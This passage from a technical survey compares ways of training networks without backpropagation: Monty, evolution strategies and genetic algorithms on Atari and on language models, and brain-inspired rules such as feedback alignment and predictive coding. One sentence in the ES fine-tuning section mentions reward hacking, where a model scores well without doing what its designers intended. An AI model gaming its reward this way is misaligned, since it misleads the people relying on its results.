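The pretrained transformer did much worse when the objects came one at a time. Leadholm and colleagues trained each system on one object at a time and, after each, tested it on every object so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over the 77 objects, while the transformer largely forgot the earlier ones. Monty is unlikely to forget because it gives each new object its own reference frame and leaves the others unchanged. A pretrained network with frozen weights and a stored list of examples would have been a fairer comparison, since it would also remember earlier objects, but the experiment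 did not include one.

Leadholm and colleagues estimate that training Monty took about 34,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than training the transformer from scratch (the paper prints "34,0000"), and 528 million times fewer than pretraining the transformer and then adapting it to the household objects. Almost all of the second figure comes from pretraining, which took 1.26 billion image passes, against about 27,000 for the adaptation. Developers need to pretrain a network only once and can then reuse it for many tasks. By the same method of counting, the adaptation alone took about 11,000 times as many operations as training Monty.

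Monty also compared well on the number of operations needed to recognise an object, but that number grows in proportion to how many objects it has learned. With 21,000 objects, about the number of categories in the photographs used for pretraining, each recognition would take about 270 times as many operations. Leadholm and colleagues hope to slow this growth by merging similar models and building objects from shared parts.

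The Monty experiments did not include a comparison with specialist systems for estimating an object's position and rotation. *3D Object Perception Transformer* (2026) describes one such system, which ranked first in 7 of 11 tracks at the BOP Challenge 2025, an open competition, and is meant for industrial work such as picking parts out of bins. Monty's test showed each object alone.

### From household objects to general intelligence

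A test on 77 rigid objects is little evidence on whether one algorithm can produce all of intelligence. A stronger test would apply the same learning module to sound or language and see whether it still learned quickly. The Thousand Brains Project's *Capabilities of the System* predicts that the system should eventually handle language and abstract concepts, and that these abilities will follow from the principles it already uses. In the forum thread *What sets Monty apart?*, a reply defending the design predicts that two levels of hierarchy are enough for nearly any problem. Reference frames have an obvious meaning for a mug, but it is less clear what it would mean to rotate an argument or move a sensor across it.

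Monty's success would not confirm the theory of the cortex either, because Monty simplifies it. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) objects that the theory treats the order of sensations as fundamental, while Monty stores each sensation as a static list of numbers. It proposes code that would keep the order. The experiments support the narrower claim that storing observations by location on an object makes learning fast and protects old knowledge.

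The Thousand Brains Project replies that it is optimising for properties that the usual benchmarks don't measure. Its *Application Criteria* says that Monty is for moving sensors, not static datasets, and should do best where data, labels or computing power are scarce, or where a system must keep learning. It also describes Monty as a research project that is not ready to plug into existing products. This is a reasonable defence against a demand for ImageNet scores, but it is harder to reconcile with the project's *Major Milestone Alert 🚨 Two new papers!*, which announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Leadholm and colleagues wrote that their main purpose was not to show that Monty is superior to all other learning systems.

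Progress in 2026 has mostly been in engineering and theory. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reports 197 merged code changes in the first quarter, a working prototype that connects Monty to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and better modelling of objects made of parts. The group was still working on recognising categories, such as mugs in general rather than one particular mug, and on objects that change shape. The project's *Object Behaviors* describes how columns might represent a stapler whose top opens and closes.

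The Thousand Brains Project has also tested Monty outside simulation, on ultrasound scans of ten objects under water. Its *Ultrasound Perception with Monty* reports 80% accuracy when Monty trained on detailed scans and was tested on sparser ones. This was a small test, and it didn't involve new rotations because each object was scanned in a single orientation. When Monty trained in simulation and was tested on the real scans, accuracy was 30% with up to 50 observations per object and 60% with 200, compared with about 95% when both training and testing were simulated. In *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound*, the project describes learning from so little ultrasound data as a major open challenge and asks outside developers to help.

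## Scaling experiments: evolving the weights of neural networks

The main tests of Monty and AXIOM were small. Researchers have evolved networks with millions and then billions of weights, so there is better evidence of how well evolution scales. The large experiments began with video games in 2017 and have since moved to language models.

### Three ways to evolve a network

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks, copies the best ones with small random changes and discards the rest. Evolution strategies (ES) keep a single network and use randomly changed copies only to decide which way to adjust its weights.

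The one-weight problem shows how a genetic algorithm differs from ES. Suppose the parent is w = 1 and random changes produce 0.4, 1.3 and 2.1, with losses of 27.04, 11.56 and 3.24. A genetic algorithm that keeps only the best copy makes 2.1 the next parent and discards the other two. ES moves w up from 1 by an amount that depends on all three losses, and the high loss at 0.4 pushes w up just as the low loss at 2.1 does. The genetic algorithm therefore learns without a gradient, although selection usually lowers the loss.

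Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately simple genetic algorithm to play Atari games:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Have each network play one full game and record its score.
3. Keep the 20 best networks as parents.
4. Play 30 more games with each of the ten leading networks, and carry the one with the highest average into the next generation unchanged.
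5. Make 1,000 children. For each, copy a randomly chosen parent and add a random number, from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.002, to every weight.
6. Return to step 2 with the new population, and stop after a billion frames of play.

Each network had over 4 million weights, so storing and sending 1,000 copies would take a lot of memory and bandwidth. Such and colleagues instead stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for its first ancestor and one for each mutation since. A computer generates the same random numbers from the same seed, so any machine could rebuild the network from this list, which took thousands of bytes instead of millions.

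Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT in 2002 to evolve a network's wiring along with its weights. It starts with tiny networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. NEAT also combines pairs of parent networks, which is difficult when their wiring differs, so it gives every new connection a serial number and lines up the parents' connections by number. A new unit usually lowers a network's score until evolution has tuned its weights. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species, which gives new designs time to improve.

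Networks that grow one unit at a time stay small. Before 2017, the largest evolved networks for robot control that Such and colleagues knew of had 1,560 weights. HyperNEAT, a successor to NEAT, avoids this limit by evolving a small network that computes a larger network's weights from the positions of the units they connect. In the Atari game Frostbite, it scored 2,260 and a leading gradient method scored 180, but in Breakout it scored 2.8 and the same method scored 552.

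### Games and simulated robots in 2017

Those scores appear in a comparison by Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI. Their 2017 paper, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that ES could run in parallel on a very large number of processors. Each worker perturbs the network using a random seed that the other workers know, plays the game and sends out only its score. Every worker can then rebuild all the perturbations and compute the same update. Workers that use backpropagation have to exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight.

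Their hardest test was teaching a simulated humanoid robot to walk. ES took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores made it about 66 times as fast. The networks were small by today's standards. According to Such and colleagues, the released settings for this task produce a network with about 167,000 weights.

Salimans and colleagues also trained ES on 51 Atari games for a billion frames each, which took an hour per game on 720 cores. They compared it with A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation to make successful actions more likely. ES scored higher than A3C's published one-day results on 23 games and lower on 28. A3C trained on only 320 million frames but used about as much computation, because it also runs a backward pass and trains a second network to predict future rewards. Some of the gaps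 were large, with ES scoring 11,200 to A3C's 106 on Kangaroo but only 9.5 to A3C's 552 on Breakout.

The one-day results made A3C look weaker than it was. On Zaxxon it scored 2,659 after a day, compared with 6,380 for ES, but Such and colleagues list 24,622 for A3C after about four days.

ES usually needed more data too. It took seven to eight times as many steps to match TRPO, another gradient method, on two simulated walking and hopping robots, but fewer on two easier robots. ES also depended on how the network was built. In some Atari games, the perturbed copies of a standard network pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so their scores were uninformative. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the signals inside the network against a fixed set of reference frames.

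In theory, ES has an advantage over A3C because it does not get noisier as the number of actions in a game grows. As this predicts, ES learned Pong about equally fast whether it chose an action on every frame or every fourth frame.

Such and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm on 13 Atari games. They picked five because ES had done well on them and four because it had done badly, and took the other four in alphabetical order. They compared the algorithm with other methods, including DQN, which uses backpropagation to learn the value of each possible action, and *random search*, which generates networks at random and keeps the best. The table shows six of the games.

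| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

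The genetic algorithm beat each of DQN, A3C and ES on six of the 13 games. It took about four hours on a desktop computer, against seven to ten days for DQN. But DQN used only a fifth as many frames, and Such and colleagues compared against the original DQN, although a much-improved version called Rainbow already existed.

The random-search scores make the result harder to interpret. Random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. In under an hour it found a network that scored 3,620 on Frostbite by building an igloo block by block and then walking into it, which usually takes many correct jumps. The genetic algorithm did better than random search on all 13 games, so selection helped. But beating a method that random search can also beat is weak evidence of good learning. Such and colleagues concluded that some of these games are easier than they look and that the gradient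 methods were for some reason doing badly on them.

On the humanoid robot, the genetic algorithm needed about 1,500 generations to reach the score that counts as solving the task, while ES needed about 100. The genetic algorithm also ended with slightly worse performance.

Genetic algorithms did have an advantage in exploration. Such and colleagues built a maze in which a robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the goal in a straight line, which leads it into a dead end. *Novelty search* ignores the reward and selects the networks whose robots finish furthest from where others have finished. Using novelty search, the genetic algorithm evolved a network of over 4 million weights that reached the goal. ES, DQN, the ordinary genetic algorithm and a relative of A3C all got stuck. In eight of ten runs, ES failed to get through a narrow corridor early in the maze, probably because it improves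 the average score of its perturbed copies and many of those hit the walls. The gradient methods used only their standard ways of exploring, and Such and colleagues accept that better ones might have solved the maze.

Interest in evolving large networks then faded. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a widespread belief that ES would not work on models of modern size. The belief was reasonable, since earlier work had used 10,000 or more perturbations per step for networks of a few million weights or less, and the error in the estimate grows with the number of weights. Another reason, suggested by the 2017 results, is that ES is most attractive when rewards arrive late and a simulator can easily generate data. Much of the field soon turned to language models, which get a smooth loss for every word they predict, so a backward pass is available and far more informative than a single score.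 Genetic algorithms also made little progress at scale. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 attempt to fine-tune about 9.5 million weights of a transformer, which did worse than Adam, the standard gradient-based optimiser.

### Making large populations affordable

Graphics chips can multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from memory. When a chip runs an ordinary model, it loads a weight matrix once and applies it to thousands of inputs. In plain ES, every member of the population has its own matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the chip must load or generate 16.8 million new weights for each member, and it uses each weight only once per input.

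EGGROLL, by Sarkar and colleagues, builds each perturbation from two short lists of numbers instead. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Give every worker the current weights and the random seeds of all the other workers.
2. For each member of the population and each weight matrix, draw a random list A with one number per output and a random list B with one number per input. The perturbation of the weight from input j to output i is Aᵢ × Bⱼ, times a small σ.
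3. Run the perturbed model on some data and record one score.
4. Share the scores, and have each worker regenerate everyone's lists from the seeds.
5. Average the perturbations, weighting each by its score, and move the weights by a small multiple of the result.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new weights.

For the 4,096-wide layer, the two lists hold 8,192 numbers, about 2,000 times fewer than a full perturbation. The chip never has to build the perturbed matrix. With inputs x, the perturbed layer's output is the ordinary output plus σ × A × (B·x), where B·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in B and x. If x = (2, 3), B = (1, −1) and A = (1, 2), then B·x = −1, and the corrections to the two outputs are −σ and −2σ. All members share the large multiplication by the main weights, and each adds only a correction that takes little computation.

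Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it, and over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for large networks and populations. A single EGGROLL perturbation can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the average of several thousand can change it in any direction. In 16 reinforcement-learning tasks with small networks, EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

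The shortcut can fail in principle. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* constructs a function on which EGGROLL, with one pair of lists per matrix, moves away from the best point even when it starts next to it. This happens only when the perturbations are large enough to reach regions where the function is no longer close to a parabola.

### Fine-tuning models that backpropagation has already trained

Qiu and colleagues applied ES to every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using just 30 perturbations per step. Their main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, the usual reinforcement-learning methods for this kind of fine-tuning. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved,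 using the best of four GRPO variants for each model.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | Best GRPO variant | ES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
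| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best on all seven models with the same settings, while Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model. This is good evidence that ES is easy to use. The size of its lead is less certain, because GRPO's results depended heavily on the software. On the 1.5-billion model, one implementation of GRPO reached 14.8% and another 27.8%, a larger gap than the one between the best variant and ES. PPO was tested in only one implementation, the one in which GRPO did worse on most models.

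ES and reinforcement learning performed about equally well on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues used ES to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on competition problems and compared it with three published models trained with reinforcement learning. On a standard test of 500 problems, the original model solved 53.0%, three versions fine-tuned with ES solved between 76.6% and 80.6%, and the published models solved between 78.0% and 80.6%. One of the published models had also trained on different problems. ES also raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, but that test included no comparison with reinforcement learning.

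The paper also reports that results from GRPO varied 15.5 times as much from run to run as those from ES. This figure comes from a different task, which rewarded short answers, with four runs per setting. It is the ratio of the larger of GRPO's two standard deviations, 0.062, to the smaller of ES's two, 0.004. The ratio of GRPO's smaller value, 0.038, to ES's larger one, 0.008, is about 5. ES was clearly steadier in this test, but four runs are too few to say by how much. Its apparent resistance to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) was seen on the same task.

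Sarkar and colleagues found a similar advantage for EGGROLL over GRPO on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-weight model solved 35% of validation puzzles in Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. RWKV-7 suits evolution unusually well because its memory stays the same size as the text grows, which leaves room on the chip for more members of the population. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel on one chip, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

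GRPO no longer fitted in memory on the same hardware when the RWKV model had 14 billion weights, but EGGROLL raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. With the same training time, an 8-billion-weight model scored 14.1 percentage points higher on school-level maths problems with the one-evaluation estimate from *EGGROLL, Unrolled* than with the original method.

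All of these models had already learned language, and much of their arithmetic, by backpropagation on enormous amounts of text. ES made only small changes to weights that were already good. The experiments support replacing reinforcement learning with ES in the last stage of training, but they provide little evidence about whether ES could replace backpropagation in the first stage.

### Training from random weights

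Training a language model from scratch is a much harder test. The usual measure is how well the model predicts the next byte of text, which is roughly one character in plain English. Lower loss is better, and a model that gives all 256 possible bytes equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per byte.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a recurrent network with six layers of 256 units and 8-bit integer weights. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. Both models were poor, giving the correct byte a typical probability of about 9% and 8% respectively. Populations as small as two did far worse on the same data.

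This experiment shows that evolution can train a network of integers from scratch and that extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of data. It does not show that evolution can beat backpropagation. The transformer had a different architecture, used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and learned with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, the usual choice for transformers. Both models saw just 16 sequences per step, so only EGGROLL could spend more computation on the same data. Its largest population used about 180 times as much total GPU time as the transformer.

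Chaubard and colleagues ran a more controlled test with SOMA, a system that reduces noise by giving each part of the model its own loss. SOMA sorts its training text into N groups by topic and trains a separate small recurrent network, called an expert, on each group. To predict new text, it averages the predictions of up to four experts whose topics match. SOMA still uses exact gradients to train the layer that turns the network's internal state into a prediction, but the formula for them needs no backward pass through the rest of the network.

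The models have about 8.44 million weights in total, and each was trained for about 150 GPU-hours. Losses are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The last column gives losses on Wikipedia text, on which none of the models had further training.

| Model | Perturbations per step | Updates | Test loss | Loss on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOMA, two experts | 64 | 65,000 per expert | 1.76 | 2.07 |
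| Single network | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Single network | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| Single network | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| EGGROLL | 1,048,576 | 7,400 | 2.21 | 2.49 |

The comparison between SOMA and the single networks is reasonably fair. They all use the same type of recurrent unit, and in a separate, much shorter test, Chaubard and colleagues gave SOMA and the single network the same amount of tuning. SOMA did better with all three random seeds, by about 0.04 nats. The long runs in the table used one seed each. EGGROLL's result is harder to interpret because its network used a different type of recurrent unit, updated its weights after every 100 bytes instead of 1,024, and did not get the same tuning. The network also used 32-bit numbers, whereas Sarkar and colleagues designed their own model around 8-bit integers.

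Chaubard and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model with backpropagation. These results stop at about 100 GPU-hours and come from a different set of test passages than the table above, but the two columns for each budget are directly comparable.

| Number of experts | SOMA method, 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 50 GPU-hours | SOMA method, 100 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 100 GPU-hours |
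| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (single network) | 2.12 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

After 100 GPU-hours, the best model trained without backpropagation typically gives the correct byte a probability of about 16%, compared with about 36% for the best model trained with it. Hardware and training settings differed somewhat, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chaubard and colleagues say their results show no advantage over backpropagation.

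Splitting the network into two experts helped when training without backpropagation but hurt when training with it. Experts that train separately can't share what they learn, so the split helps only when the gradient estimates are so noisy that having fewer weights to estimate outweighs this disadvantage. In a direct test with four experts, using separate losses instead of their sum lowered the test loss by 0.035 nats after 1,000 updates, which is small compared with the difference of about one nat between training with and without backpropagation.

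More computation has not closed the gap with backpropagation at this size. The longest SOMA run, with 256 experts, reached 1.71 after 41,900 GPU-hours. The single network trained with backpropagation reached 1.02 on the same passages after 50 GPU-hours.

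## Scaling experiments: learning rules modelled on the brain

Evolution strategies are noisy because each trial returns a single score for millions of weights. Backpropagation avoids this by giving every weight its own signal, but neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could compute those signals the same way. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that give each weight its own signal using only pathways and measurements a brain could plausibly have.

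### The case against backpropagation in the brain

Francis Crick made this case in 1989, three years after Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation. The best-known part of the argument is the *weight transport problem*. In the two-weight network y = v·(u·x), the backward pass multiplies the output error by v when computing the gradient for u. Synapses carry signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second, backward connection and would have to keep its strength equal to v as v changed.

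Backpropagation also needs a separate backward phase. The network has to finish its forward pass, store every unit's activity, and then send error signals back without disturbing that activity. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) points out that feedback in the brain, by contrast, is known to change the activity of the neurons it reaches.

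Finally, each update depends on an error measured at the network's output, which may be many layers away, but a synapse has access only to nearby signals. The brain does broadcast some global signals, such as dopamine, which may encode how far a reward differed from what the animal expected. But according to *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), such signals are probably not the main way the brain assigns credit.

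The usual reply is that the brain may approximate backpropagation, though nobody yet knows the brain's learning rule. Bartunov and colleagues infer that the brain has a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm, because people learn complicated skills that have little to do with their evolution. Backpropagation had succeeded on hard tasks such as ImageNet where other methods failed. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites models of the cortex that approximate backpropagation by using separate branches of a neuron's input tree for different signals.

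Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small image network with each of four learning rules and compared its activity with brain scans of three people. In the one visual area where training improved the match, the four rules did not differ reliably. The paper's main result was that an untrained network matched the first visual area better than one trained by backpropagation, but this later turned out to depend on how the analysis scaled the network's units.

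### Feedback alignment on two hidden units

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the backward connections need not match the forward ones. Let δ be the error signal that reaches a layer, W the forward weights from that layer to the next, and f′ the slope of each unit's response. Backpropagation uses W in reverse, written Wᵀ. The alternatives replace it:

- Backpropagation: δ = (Wᵀ × δ of the next layer) × f′
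- Feedback alignment: δ = (B × δ of the next layer) × f′, where B is a fixed set of random numbers
- Direct feedback alignment: δ = (B × δ of the output) × f′, with a different B for each layer
- Sign-symmetry: the same as backpropagation, but with only the plus and minus signs of W

Each weight then changes by −δ times the activity of its input, times a step size. In direct feedback alignment, every layer gets its signal directly from the output, so layers can update at the same time.

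It is not obvious why random feedback should work. We can take the point x = 2, y = 6 again, with two hidden units, so that y = v₁·(u₁·x) + v₂·(u₂·x). Let u start at (0, 0) and v at (0.5, −0.5), and let the fixed feedback weights be (1, 1). The output is 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (0 − 6) = −12. Backpropagation would give u a gradient of −12 × 2 × (0.5, −0.5), which is (−12, 12). Feedback alignment gives −12 × 2 × (1, 1), which is (−24, −24). The two are at right angles, so the first update does nothing for the output. The weights v sit next to the output and need no feedback connection, so they follow their true gradient throughout. With a step size of 0.02, training goes like this:

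| Update | Output before it | v before it | Angle between the update to u and the true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (0.50, −0.50) | 90° |
| 2 | 0 | (0.50, −0.50) | 90° |
| 3 | 0.88 | (0.73, −0.27) | 65° |
| 4 | 3.41 | (1.12, 0.12) | 39° |
| 5 | 5.72 | (1.41, 0.41) | 29° |
| 6 | 6.03 | (1.44, 0.44) | 28° |

Every update adds a multiple of (1, 1) to u, so the two hidden units become active together. The updates to v are proportional to that activity, so v also turns towards (1, 1). The true gradient for u depends on v, so it turns towards the direction of the feedback alignment updates. The forward weights therefore adapt to the fixed feedback. Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the random feedback signal comes, on average, within 90° of the signal backpropagation would send.

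A network can also learn its feedback weights. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) describes two ways to do so. The *weight mirror* adds noise to one layer and measures how the next layer's input varies with it. If a connection has strength 0.5, noise with a variance of 1 produces a covariance of 0.5, so the weight can be inferred without reading it directly. The *Kolen–Pollack* method applies the same updates to the forward and backward weights and lets both decay slightly, so their initial difference fades.

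### Sending back activity instead of errors

Target propagation gives each layer a target activity and trains it on the difference between its activity and that target, instead of on a gradient. In the network with u = 2, v = 0.5 and x = 2, the middle value is 4 and the output is 2, while the correct output is 6. A second set of connections learns to invert the forward step. A perfect inverse of multiplying by 0.5 is multiplying by 2, so the correct output of 6 gives the middle value a target of 12, and u changes in proportion to 12 − 4.

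Learned inverses are imperfect. If the inverse multiplied by 1.8, a correct output of 2 would give the middle layer a target of 3.6, disturbing its activity of 4 even though that was already right. *Difference target propagation* corrects this by taking the layer's current activity, adding the inverse of the target output and subtracting the inverse of the actual output. Here both outputs are 2, so the target is 4 + 1.8 × 2 − 1.8 × 2 = 4.

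In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and extra units hold the difference between the predicted and actual activity. To train the same network, we fix the output at 6 and let the middle value move until the sum of the two squared errors is as small as possible. It settles at 5.6, which leaves an error of 1.6 at the middle and 3.2 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to the error after it times the activity before it, which gives 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 for u and 3.2 × 5.6 = 17.9 for v. The ratio is 1 to 5.6, compared with 1 to 4 for backpropagation. If the correct output were 2.1, very close to the current one, the ratio would be 1 to 4.04. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz proved in 2017 that the two methods agree under certain conditions of this kind.

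*Equilibrium propagation* uses a network whose units influence one another in both directions until they settle. The network settles once freely and once with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. Each connection then changes by the product of its two units' activities in the nudged state minus the same product in the free state, with the difference divided by the strength of the nudge.

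For example, suppose an input of 4 drives one unit, which is connected with strength 0.5 to an output unit whose correct value is 6. The two units settle at 5.33 and 2.67 without a nudge, and at 5.53 and 3.06 with a nudge of 0.1. The rule then gives a change of about 26.9, compared with 29.6 from the exact gradient of half the squared error. With a nudge of 0.01, the rule gives 29.3.

This method has its own biological problem. It relies on an energy that falls as the network settles, which requires connections to be equally strong in both directions. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that cortical neurons either excite or inhibit all the neurons they connect to. Connections between an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron therefore have opposite signs in the two directions, and a network with such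 connections may have no energy function.

### Rules without an error from the output

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as an image with its correct label, and the other uses false data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to make its *goodness*, the sum of its squared activities, high on real data and low on false data. For a single unit with activity h = w·x, the derivative of goodness with respect to w is 2·h·x, so when both ends of a connection are active, its weight grows on real data and shrinks on false data.

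Under the basic Hebbian rule, a connection grows in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. This would make weights grow without limit, so practical versions add decay. *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, which biologists have measured in real neurons, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. These rules replace the gradient with a measure of how closely the two neurons' activity coincides, which doesn't indicate whether the network's answer was right. *Three-factor rules* add that information by multiplying the change by a broadcast signal such as reward.

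*E-prop*, a rule for spiking networks, combines a record of recent coincidences at each synapse with an error signal specific to each neuron. It learned to recognise speech sounds and play the Atari games Pong and Fishing Derby, performing nearly as well as backpropagation. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) uses a model neuron's branches, or dendrites, to compute its updates locally.

### Small images, then ImageNet

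Bartunov and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of biologically motivated methods on ImageNet. Lillicrap was one of them, so they had no reason to want feedback alignment to fail. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some variants came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, where guessing would get 0.1% of the images right, backpropagation classified 28.6% correctly, feedback alignment 6.9%, and the best version of target propagation 1.7%.

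A standard convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image. Neurons cannot do this, so Bartunov and colleagues gave each position its own weights. The extra weights made their networks hard to fit in memory, which kept them small. Even backpropagation did better with a standard network, at 36.1%.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, therefore repeated the test with standard convolutional networks and added sign-symmetry. On ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and about 11.7 million weights, sign-symmetry classified 62.1% of images correctly, compared with 66.9% for backpropagation and 9.5% for feedback alignment. On AlexNet, sign-symmetry reached 52.4% and backpropagation 50.9%. When they trained the last layer of ResNet-18 with backpropagation and the other layers with feedback alignment,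 accuracy rose from 9.5% to 27.0%.

The table below shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each network classified correctly on its first guess. The figures for the weight mirror, product feedback alignment and forward-forward come from Al Mubasher and Awad, who list the best later results for each method. The rest come from Xiao and colleagues and from *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

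| Method | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | ResNet-18, 11.7 million weights | 9.5 | 66.9 | 57.4 |
| Sign-symmetry (2018) | ResNet-18 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 4.8 |
| Weight mirror (2019) | ResNet-50, 25.6 million weights | 76.6 | 77.1 | 0.5 |
| Product feedback alignment (2024) | ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 0.4 |
| Forward-forward variant (2025) | Not the same as the baseline's | 26.2 | 76.2 | 50.0 |
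| Direct feedback alignment (2026) | ResNet-32, 32 layers | 44.2 | 69.2 | 25.0 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (2026) | ResNet-32 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 7.9 |
| Direct feedback alignment (2026) | ViT-Tiny, usually about 5.7 million weights | 0.7 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (2026) | ViT-Tiny | 66.3 | 73.6 | 7.3 |

Product feedback alignment gets its small gap by splitting the feedback path into a product of two matrices. That gap is for the better of two versions, and the other trails backpropagation by 1.2 points. The forward-forward baseline is a well-tuned ResNet-50, so part of forward-forward's gap may come from the network.

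### Transformers and deeper networks

ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, barely learned anything with plain direct feedback alignment. The nonlinear version gives each part of the network a small helper network, which learns to predict the correct label from that part's activity, and sends the output error back through the helper. Unlike feedback through a fixed random matrix, the helper's feedback changes with the image and improves during training.

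This is the strongest transformer result of 2026 among these methods, but the ImageNet runs still relied on backpropagation. Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules, used backpropagation inside each one, and trained the helpers by gradient descent. The method loses accuracy as it depends less on backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation throughout, 55.4% when divided into four modules, and 50.5% when divided into 16.

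Its main attraction is speed. Lin and colleagues estimated that if every layer of ResNet-32 updated in parallel, the backward step would take 0.78 milliseconds instead of 3.45. They did not estimate the time for a full training run.

The largest tests of the other methods use datasets smaller than ImageNet. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, predictive coding has trained networks of about 15 layers on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with results approaching those of backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation had an error rate of 11.7% on CIFAR-10, within about 0.6 points of backpropagation. Dendritic Localized Learning trained residual networks and transformers competitively on CIFAR and on small subsets of ImageNet.

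Brain-inspired learning rules are largely untested on language. *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020) trained a transformer on more than 100 million tokens of text, but Al Mubasher and Awad found no result for any brain-inspired rule at the scale of a GPT model. The networks in the table have between a few million and 26 million weights, about a thousandth as many as an ordinary large language model.

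### Do the best methods follow the gradient most closely?

Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, sign-symmetry and the weight mirror are forms of estimated-gradient learning because they send the output error back through a substitute for the true weights. Ikemoto groups target propagation, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation with the weight mirror as methods that approach the true gradient under certain conditions. Hebbian learning and spike-timing rules are non-gradient methods. Forward-forward is a borderline case because each layer can follow the exact gradient of its own goodness measure, but that gradient is not an estimate of the gradient of the network's error.

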